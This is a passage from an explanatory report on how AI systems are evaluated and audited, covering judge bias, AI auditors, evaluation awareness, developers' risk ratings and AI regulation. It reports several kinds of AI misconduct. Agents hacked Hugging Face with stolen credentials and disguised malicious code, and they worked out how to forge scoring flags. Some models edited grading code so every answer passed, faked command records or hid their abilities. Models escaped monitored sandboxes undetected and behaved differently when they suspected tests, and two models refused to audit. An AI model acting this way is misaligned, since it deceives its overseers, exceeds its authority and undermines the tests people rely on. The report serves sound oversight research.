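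*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), which tested ten judges, also found that quality explained much of the apparent bias. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections far above all others, but nearly all the other judges ranked Kimi's selections near the top too. Two judges that gave inflated scores and barely distinguished good work from bad accounted for the rest of the apparent bias. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers found no significant self-preference on any aspect of quality. The effect still varied considerably between judges, so an average near zero doesn't show that the particular model a supplier wants to use is unbiased.

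The evidence that judges favour related models is somewhat stronger. *Who Judges Matters* cites a 2025 study that adjusted for answer quality and still found that judges favoured models from their own family. Pombal and colleagues (2026) found the same when judges scored answers against a written rubric. Another study found that judges favour models that behave similarly to them, so choosing a judge from a different company may not prevent this bias.

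Several remedies are easy to apply, but their results are mixed. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own answer with a reference score from other judges. It reports that the style of the text and the judge's later training data both affect self-preference, and that changing them can reduce it. An assessor could therefore rewrite all answers in one style and hide who wrote them before the judge sees them. Roytburg and colleagues found that having the judge reason step by step before it votes helped in some cases but made Qwen models favour themselves more.

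None of these remedies helps a judge that can't identify the right answer. In the table's first row, Llama 3.3 70B also voted for other models' inferior answers about 42% of the time. Replacing it with an equally weak judge would remove the favouritism but leave most of the mistakes.

### When two checks miss the same faults

Suppose one model checks Wardnote's notes and misses 10% of the faulty ones, so the supplier adds a second model that also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the models learned from similar data, however, they will probably find the same accents difficult. For two checks with the same miss rate *p*, and a correlation of *r* between their misses, the chance that both miss a fault is:

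*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If each check misses 10% of faults (*p* = 0.1) and their misses have a correlation of 0.5 (*r* = 0.5), both checks miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5% of faults. Out of 1,000 faulty notes, 55 would get past both checks, compared with 10 if the mistakes were independent. The second check catches only 45% of the faults that the first one missed, although it catches 90% of faults when tested alone.

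A weaker check can therefore be valuable if it tends to miss different faults. A nurse who misses 40% of faults, independently of the first model, would reduce the share that both miss to 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%. In this example, any independent check that misses fewer than 55% of faults would catch more of the first model's misses than the second model does.

A supplier can estimate the correlation between two checks' misses by planting faults and counting how many both checks miss. If each check misses 10% of 200 planted faults, both should miss about two of the same faults when their misses are independent, and about 11 when the correlation is 0.5. Agreement between two models on ordinary notes doesn't reveal the correlation, because the models can agree on a note and both be wrong.

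### AI agents as investigators

An unusually difficult audit in August 2026 showed why assessors use AI and what can go wrong. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, the website for sharing AI models, during cybersecurity tests the previous month. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long.

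Three people couldn't read all the records, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol search them, summarise what happened and pick out passages for people to inspect. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly judging its own behaviour, under human direction.

METR said these analysis agents were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second agent using the same model made the account worse by suggesting that the first might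 have overstated the problem.

The researchers checked the work in several ways:

- They read selected passages themselves, though the agents' reports came to well over 1,000 pages and were often hard to interpret without context.
- They took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had produced each one, which suggested that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant board activity.
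- They tested their method for reconstructing times against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI could retrieve.

The second and third checks give good reason to trust that the records are complete and the order of events is correct. They don't test whether the agents interpreted a passage correctly, which is where the errors of judgement occurred. METR also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis. At least 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, although the fakes the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot.

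METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that a comparable investigation in the time available would have been completely infeasible without AI. The realistic alternative was therefore a much narrower investigation. Readers can best use the report by relying more on its counts than on its descriptions of what individual agents were trying to do.

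In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled. With the auditors set to raise false alarms on 5% of innocent transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all the cases in which an agent had cheated on its task and about 80% of those in which an agent had hidden its abilities. Many of the hidden-ability cases were artificial, because researchers had told the model to do badly and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. Two of the newer models that Hall and Thompson tried, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit at all.

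When misbehaviour is rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose agents hide their abilities in 100 of 10,000 transcripts. The auditor catches 80 of them and also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only 80 of the 575 flagged transcripts, or 14%, are real cases, and the auditor misses another 20. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable where an auditor must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is.

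The true share can be estimated because the auditor's error rates are known. If the auditor flags 5.75% of transcripts, catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the true share must be (5.75 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 1%. But when the behaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can greatly change the estimate. If the false-alarm rate on new transcripts had risen unnoticed to 6%, the same calculation would give 2.3%, more than double the true share. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether models are lenient towards others from the same company, so their figures don't settle that question.

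### Judging work that has no answer key

Much of an assessor's work is judging things such as whether a safety plan is any good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on this kind of judgement by giving them 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair experts preferred. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for chance.

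Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill. With 92 pairs, random guessing has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so 60% is only about two standard deviations above chance. When Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models have evidently not improved at this task, though they have become much better at many others.

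An AI assessor is therefore least reliable for the vaguest criteria, such as whether a company follows "some" or "most" best practices. A supplier could still use a model to find the relevant passages and leave the grading to people. Human grades would be imperfect too, since people are estimated to match the experts on only about three in four pairs.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the company, the model being measured and the models doing the rating were all closely related.

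If the raters wrongly credited Claude with leading 10% of the work that people had led, a true share of about 18% would appear as 26%. The same error rate would have produced a figure of at least 10% in February, when Anthropic reported less than 1%. So if the raters and methods were the same in both months, a constant bias of that size can't explain the result. The bias could still have grown, for example because it is harder to tell who led a project when people and Claude both contribute to every step. Human researchers or another company's model could test this by rating a random sample of the same projects.

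### When a model suspects a test

AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes the tests less informative about how they behave otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

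In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

A pass is weaker evidence when a model can recognise tests and behave well in them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous habit, and that a test exposes the habit 90% of the time if the model doesn't recognise the test. If the model never recognises tests, a pass reduces the chance of a hidden habit from 20% to about 2%. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those, the test exposes the habit only 9% of the time, and a pass provides almost no reassurance because it reduces the chance only to about 18.5%.

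Considering whether something is a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, however, so the 96% can't be used as the recognition rate in that calculation. Researchers have found effects in both directions:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task designed to tempt models to cheat, stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative.
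- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. The correct objective and an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

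OpenAI's result fits poorly with the simple account that models behave well when someone is watching. A model that misunderstands a test can also look more dangerous than it is. In both cases, the test result no longer predicts ordinary behaviour, and evaluators need to know the direction and size of the effect to correct for it.

Anthropic had an AI investigator examine Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits, and an AI judge score the findings. The judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers can't adjust the audit results without that information. The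 outside evaluator Apollo Research found so much test awareness in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker safeguard. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best in AISI's tests was about six minutes. AISI also told models to escape from a weakly protected test environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 tried, it escaped undetected 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards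 switched off, and the monitor caught almost all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

The best remedy is to compare test results with behaviour in ordinary use, as OpenAI has begun to do routinely. The same comparison makes sense for an AI assessor. If Wardnote's supplier plants faults that look artificial, a model may check those notes with special care and do worse on real notes.

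### Results that a machine can check

These problems matter much less when a result can be checked without relying on the model that produced it. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a comparatively small program checks the steps. A wrong step fails whether it was written by a professor or by an AI model with a strong preference for its own work. If a model succeeds after a thousand faulty proofs, the successful proof is as sound as any other. By contrast, a test result is less reliable if a supplier ran five tests and published only the best one.

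In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. One set of proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A reader can accept that result without trusting Claude or Anthropic, but it covers only memory errors in programs that do one thing at a time, on inputs within the size limit. If the same model also chooses what to prove, it can leave out the property that matters, much as a developer can leave a function out of a Common Criteria security target.

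Automatic scoring is weaker than proof when a model can pass without doing what the score is meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. Hall and Thompson describe a case in which OpenAI's o3 model found that it shared some code with the program grading it, and changed that code so that every answer would pass.

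The agents in the Hugging Face incident came close to the same result. Each had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret code, or flag, as proof. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in. They held back because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the flags alone would have earned a pass. A machine-checked result supports a claim only to the extent that passing the check shows the claim is true, and the checker has to be out of the model's reach.

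Wardnote's supplier could use a simple program to check that every medicine in a note also appears in the transcript of the appointment. The program would catch many phantom medicines without relying on any model's opinion of the note. But if the same model had written "fifty" in both the transcript and the note, a similar comparison of doses would pass, and only a check against the recording could reveal that the doctor had said "fifteen".

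## How AI developers' own risk ratings are made and checked

Suppose Wardnote runs on a large model that its supplier rents from OpenAI or Anthropic. The clinic then also relies on a second set of self-assigned grades, because leading developers rate how dangerous their own models are. These ratings are risk classes, so a developer makes its model look better by rating it too low, rather than too high as with an evidence tier.

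### From threshold to published rating

Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier developers, usually write a safety framework. It describes the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards that each one calls for. The developer tests a new model, decides which thresholds the model has crossed and publishes a summary called a system card. It has a choice to make at every step:

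| Step | What the developer decides | How it could make a model look safer |
|---|---|---|
| Write the thresholds | Which dangers count, and how much capability is too much | Set the bar high, or move it later |
| Test | Which tests to run, and how hard to push the model | Stop once the results look good |
| Rate | Whether the results cross a threshold | Demand firm proof before accepting a worse rating |
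| Publish | What goes into the summary | Leave out an awkward result |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, with thresholds named High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that feed into a rating from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results counted. But OpenAI draws up both lists, and if it did so after seeing the results, it could move an alarming test to the second list. Publishing the lists before testing began would prevent this.

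OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advises on safety decisions, but the company's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly review of AI companies, recommends removing that power.

### "Critical" for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI acted on its cyber rating before it had proof. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities. As a result, it was pausing work and slowing the model down, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026).

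The standard of proof matters as much as the threshold, because two developers could publish the same threshold and treat the same model very differently. If testers think there is a 30% chance that a model can break into well-protected systems, a developer that acts when it "cannot rule out" this ability would need stronger safeguards, but one that acts only after a demonstration would not.

By September 1, OpenAI had run more tests and believed that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

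AISI provided the best outside support three months later, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). Both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every run that finished. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, so the test was hard enough to distinguish between models. AISI concluded that the result supports the Critical rating for both models.

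The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI also tested only one network, while OpenAI's definition refers to many systems. Still, AISI used its own test and reached the same answer as OpenAI, and most self-assigned grades lack that kind of outside confirmation.

OpenAI also had more reason to understate this capability than to exaggerate it, because the rating brought stricter safeguard requirements and a slower launch. Some customers may read "dangerously capable" as a recommendation, but a company seeking only that publicity could have gotten it without pausing work.

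After rating the model Critical, OpenAI had to judge whether its safeguards were strong enough for release. That judgment is harder to check than the rating. AISI switched the safeguards off for its test, so the result doesn't show whether they work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers attempts to trick the model into ignoring its restrictions, but most of those tests are OpenAI's own.

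AISI and Apollo Research, two outside groups, tested the model's alignment, meaning whether it does what its developer intends. Their tests take up about three of the 24 pages in the card's alignment chapter. Most of the rest covers OpenAI's own tests, including one of whether the model deceives users when its search tool is broken.

### "Low" for Claude Mythos 5.2

OpenAI rated Astra's capabilities, whereas Anthropic rated how Claude Mythos 5.2 was likely to behave. In November 2026, Anthropic put the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour at "low". *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes some of the evidence. Anthropic placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off, and counted how often it used credentials or files from outside. The model did so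 in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

A "Low" rating is harder to confirm than a "Critical" one, whoever does the checking. One successful break-in is enough to show that a model can break in, but even a large number of safe runs can't prove that it will always behave safely. If a model does something seriously harmful once in a million tasks, testers who run 10,000 tasks have about a 1% chance of seeing it, while customers who run 100 million tasks a month would see it about 100 times.

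Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic admits makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A hypothetical model that behaved exactly like Mythos 5 when it suspected nothing, but perfectly in the 92% of scenarios it recognised as tests, would score 39% × 0.08, or about 3.1%. The fall from 39% may well be a genuine improvement, but the sandbox figure isn't enough to tell whether it is or whether Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it suspected a test.

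Outsiders confirmed some of the facts behind Anthropic's rating. AISI's tests also showed how often the model considered whether it was being tested. The model's undetected escapes in those tests don't contradict the rating, because Anthropic was rating the model's inclination, whereas AISI was measuring its skill and had told it to escape.

A clinic cannot judge from any of this whether "low" is the right word. One reader may take it to mean a 1 in 100 chance of a serious incident, and another 1 in 100,000. IEC 61508 avoids that ambiguity by giving each level a failure rate. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

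### A shelved model and weakened pledges

A developer's pass would be very weak evidence if the developer never failed its own models. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

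An internal test stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1, which already had a launch date. This is good evidence that self-assessment can work, but it is a single case. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Outsiders can't tell how narrowly other models passed, or whether OpenAI would have been as strict with no replacement on the way. It published the system card for GPT-6.2 on November 17, only weeks after the planned launch of GPT-6.1.

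The main opposing evidence had appeared in July, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. They had originally promised to pause whatever their rivals did, but some now make pausing depend on what competitors do.

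For the review, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It used public documents, such as system cards and research papers, and sent the companies a survey to fill gaps. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then judged the companies on 37 indicators in six areas:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival
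- governance and accountability
- information sharing

Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0). OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, the same grade as Google DeepMind, and Mistral came last with an F (0.33). No company got more than a D+ for existential safety.

The finding about pledges is more trustworthy than the grades. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published framework, but the grades average seven experts' opinions, which depend on the weights each expert chose, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a secretive company can score worse than an open one whose models are no safer. The panel also isn't neutral about regulation. One member, Sneha Revanur, founded a group that campaigns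 for rules on AI, although having a view on regulation doesn't make someone wrong about what a company promised.

The companies can reasonably argue that a pause by one developer may achieve little if the others carry on, and that a conditional promise they would keep is more useful than an unconditional one they would break. But the change leaves people who rely on the ratings less certain that a bad one will have any consequence. OpenAI chose to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and could choose differently next time. The institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a crossed threshold to the decision on whether to release a model.

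### Rating the audit

*GPT-6 Astra* was rated by OpenAI and then tested by a government institute, while other ratings rest almost entirely on the developer's word.

 The two situations call for different amounts of trust, and *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible:

| Level | How auditors work | What they can establish | Readiness in January 2026 |
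|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks, mostly through the interface that outside programs use, relying heavily on company information | Properties of a particular system | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on company statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with access to the model's internals and few assumptions taken for granted | Whether claims hold across the relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
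| AAL-4 | The deepest checks, designed to withstand deception | That the company isn't deceiving the auditors about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The levels grade how thorough an audit is, not how safe the model is. An AAL-2 audit could conclude that a model is dangerous, while a safer model might have passed only an AAL-1 audit. A company that advertises "AAL-2" without the auditors' conclusions is telling customers only how thoroughly the model was audited. Buyers of security products can similarly mistake the seven levels of Common Criteria for ratings of a product's security.

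Suppose a developer has three problems. Its public model gives dangerous answers to cleverly worded questions, its staff use a more powerful unreleased model that nobody monitors, and a manager has altered the test records. AAL-1 auditors have a good chance of finding the first, because they can question the public model themselves. They could easily miss the second, which lies outside the system under test. AAL-2 auditors might find it by interviewing staff and reading internal documents. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out the third, although auditors at lower levels could still find it by chance.

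This makes the lower levels most useful when the developer is honest but may have overlooked something. They offer much less protection against a company like PIP, which hid its unapproved silicone before the certifier arrived.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers. It calls for funders and companies to invest in research that would make the top two levels feasible and cost-effective. Until then, a developer can't get an AAL-4 audit just by paying more. The paper also proposes that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when their underlying assumptions stop being true. For example, if an audit assumed that a model had no internet access, its result would lapse once the developer connected the model to the internet.

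### What outside evaluators do now

Most outside assessments still use public information and publicly available products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. When developers grant more access, they usually do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. The developer can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish.

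The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes its members' practice in more detail. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three jobs that outsiders do:

- **Confirmation.** They check the developer's own assessment by repeating tests, examining the methods or following the argument from the results to the conclusion.
- **Robustness.** They test the same safety claim with methods of their own, for example by trying to get past the safeguards.
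- **Supplementation.** They provide expertise or extra staff that the developer lacks, such as biologists to design a test about dangerous pathogens.

In all three cases, a developer can truthfully report that outsiders took part, but the outsiders check more in some cases than in others. Biologists who design a test for the developer improve the evidence but don't give a second opinion on the rating. If they work under the developer's control, they may even be part of a first-party assessment under the ISO/IEC definitions.

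Different kinds of confirmation also catch different errors. Repeating a test can reveal a bug in the scoring or show that slight rewording changes the result. Examining the method can show that a test of "bioweapons skill" really measures textbook biology, but it won't reveal that somebody ran the test incorrectly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessors more often repeat selected tests than whole sets, focusing on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

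In October 2025, METR published a review of the argument in Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4 secretly undermining people's work in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. METR agreed but publicly questioned some of the reasoning and evidence. A review like this can expose a missing step in an argument, and readers learn more from an endorsement with objections than from approval alone. But a reviewer who doesn't rerun the tests may not notice if the developer has miscounted a result.

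Another weakness is that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A developer's staff may use a model for months before the public can, and some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo stood to benefit from this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator at the time, but a final test can't prevent harm that has already happened.

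In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies said they would let evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. More than 100 researchers and other specialists then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators should have full control over what they write and be open about their methods, access and terms of work. It also says AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. The letter asks companies to use several evaluators and let them report where they disagree.

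These conditions would deal with an obvious bribe but would do less about an evaluator who hopes to be invited back. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds a similar gap in the forum's AEF-1 standard, and an employment check that misses pending job offers.

OpenAI signed its first agreements for embedded assessments on November 16, with four organisations including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI signed voluntarily, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling a different commitment, the accord between AI companies and the White House. Both descriptions can be accurate,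 since the accord may require less than Altman pledged.

*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's arrangements will create meaningful oversight. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence.

### Access, evidence and repairs

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states its central point in its title and asks how to ensure that the new access produces useful results. A staff badge and a login only give an evaluator the opportunity to learn something. To produce evidence, the evaluator has to pick a claim that could be false, check records or run tests that could show it to be false, and tell outsiders the result.

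For example, a developer might claim that its monitors check every action by its internal AI agents. An embedded evaluator could spend three months attending meetings and form a favourable impression. Or the evaluator could draw 500 actions at random from the servers' own logs and look for each one in the monitoring records. If all 500 were there, the monitors would very probably be missing fewer than 0.6% of actions, by the same rule of thumb used for Wardnote's 400 clean notes. Checking the logs would take less time on site and give readers a number they can use.

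Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the outcome publicly. Apollo warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, provides some data to support that last concern. It examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, and counted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models between March 2023 and August 2026. It classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks, and 179 of those met its criteria for significant risk.

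For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. Governments did not respond much more often. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

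The 86% may overstate how many problems companies ignored, because it includes any faults that developers fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator. If companies had silently dealt with half of the 154 cases counted as having no response, they would have responded to 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. The researchers also had to judge which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate, and others might judge differently. One of the researchers, Stephen Casper, also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two works' support for stronger oversight isn't fully independent.

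A customer who sees a worrying evaluation usually can't find out whether the developer fixed the problem. Suppose an evaluator reports that the model behind Wardnote invents drug doses when a recording is noisy. A clinic using Wardnote would want to know whether the developer accepted the finding, what it changed, and whether anyone repeated the test. The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for each of these stages, modelled on oversight in fields such as food, medicines, energy and transport. A simple version would give the developer 60 days to respond publicly and let the same evaluator retest the model.

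### Why developers keep assessment in-house

Developers don't reject outside assessment, but the Frontier Model Forum insists that it can only complement internal safety work, not replace it. Its members say that internal teams know their systems and how they built them, while few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. They also say that without technical standards, two evaluators may use such different methods that nobody can compare their results. They add that repeating a test in full takes a lot of time and computing power, may require an almost identical version of the model, and can expose trade secrets or dangerous information.

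Developers' knowledge of their own models is a better reason for them to run the tests than to grade the results. OpenAI's engineers may be the best people to find out what Astra can do, but that doesn't mean OpenAI's leaders should decide alone whether the results count as Critical.

Secrecy is a problem for outside assessors, but companies in other industries already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security experts they hire to attack their systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. If some information is too sensitive even for that, an AI model could summarise or analyse it for the auditors, who would then need to check the model's work.

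The shortage of assessors is the hardest objection to answer quickly. The Pentagon's experience with CMMC shows what can happen when a rule requires more assessments than the available firms can supply. Developers are partly responsible for the shortage in AI, since evaluators can't gain experience with unreleased models unless developers give them access, but the shortage will still take time to fix.

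With so few assessors, it makes sense to send them first to the ratings where a mistake is most likely to matter. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that falls narrowly below a dangerous-capability threshold for autonomous AI research. If a developer sets the threshold at 50% on a test, assessors could check a model that scores 48% before one that scores 5%. An outside team could repeat that one test in days.

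## Which AI laws and commitments require an outside assessor

Developers still largely decide whether an outside team can repeat their tests. European Union law requires outside assessment of some AI systems, but the EU has postponed those requirements. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, though a bill in Congress would replace state rules with federal ones. Six American companies have promised the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

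| Regime | Who grades | Who chooses and pays the assessor | Who qualifies | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty for a false grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, internal control | The provider | Nobody | No outsider needed | Authorities, on request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, notified body | The notified body | Usually the provider | Bodies that a national authority has designated | The provider and authorities | The same |
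| EU Code of Practice | The developer, plus outsiders unless an exception applies | The developer | "Adequately qualified" independent evaluators | The EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, for breaking the Act |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | The developer, if it uses one | Undefined | The public, with redactions | $1 million for a first violation |
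| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer, then an auditor | The developer | Auditors with no financial interest in the developer | The public, in summary | Civil fines, higher for repeat violations |
| White House accord | The developer, then an auditor or evaluator | The developer | Undefined | A committee of the developer's board | None |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | A licensed verifier for the largest developers, an auditor for others | The developer | Verifiers need a federal licence | The government, and the public with redactions | $1 million per violation per day |

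The developer normally chooses and pays any outside assessor. None of these regimes uses the arrangement tested in the Gujarat experiment, in which the plants neither chose nor paid their auditors.

### The EU AI Act's two routes

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into risk classes, and most of its duties apply to the high-risk class. A system can enter that class in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside assessor must already check under other EU rules, as with many medical devices. It may also be high-risk because its provider intends it for one of the uses the Act lists in eight areas, which include biometrics, hiring, education, credit and policing.

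Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. Under internal control, the provider does this alone. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark.

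Under the other route, a notified body examines the quality system and the documentation. It can ask for the training data, and it must run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory. It returns for periodic audits. The certifier that failed to notice PIP was using the wrong silicone was a notified body.

For seven of the eight listed areas, internal control is the only route, so a company whose software ranks job applicants or scores borrowers never needs an outside assessor under the Act, however many people it affects. In the eighth area, biometrics, providers may choose internal control if they have fully applied official technical standards that cover the requirements. Otherwise, they must go to a notified body. AI in regulated products follows the route set by that product's rules.

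The Act limits outside assessment at first because certifiers had long experience with product safety but little with AI used in hiring or lending. A buyer therefore often can't tell from the label "high-risk" whether an outsider has examined the system.

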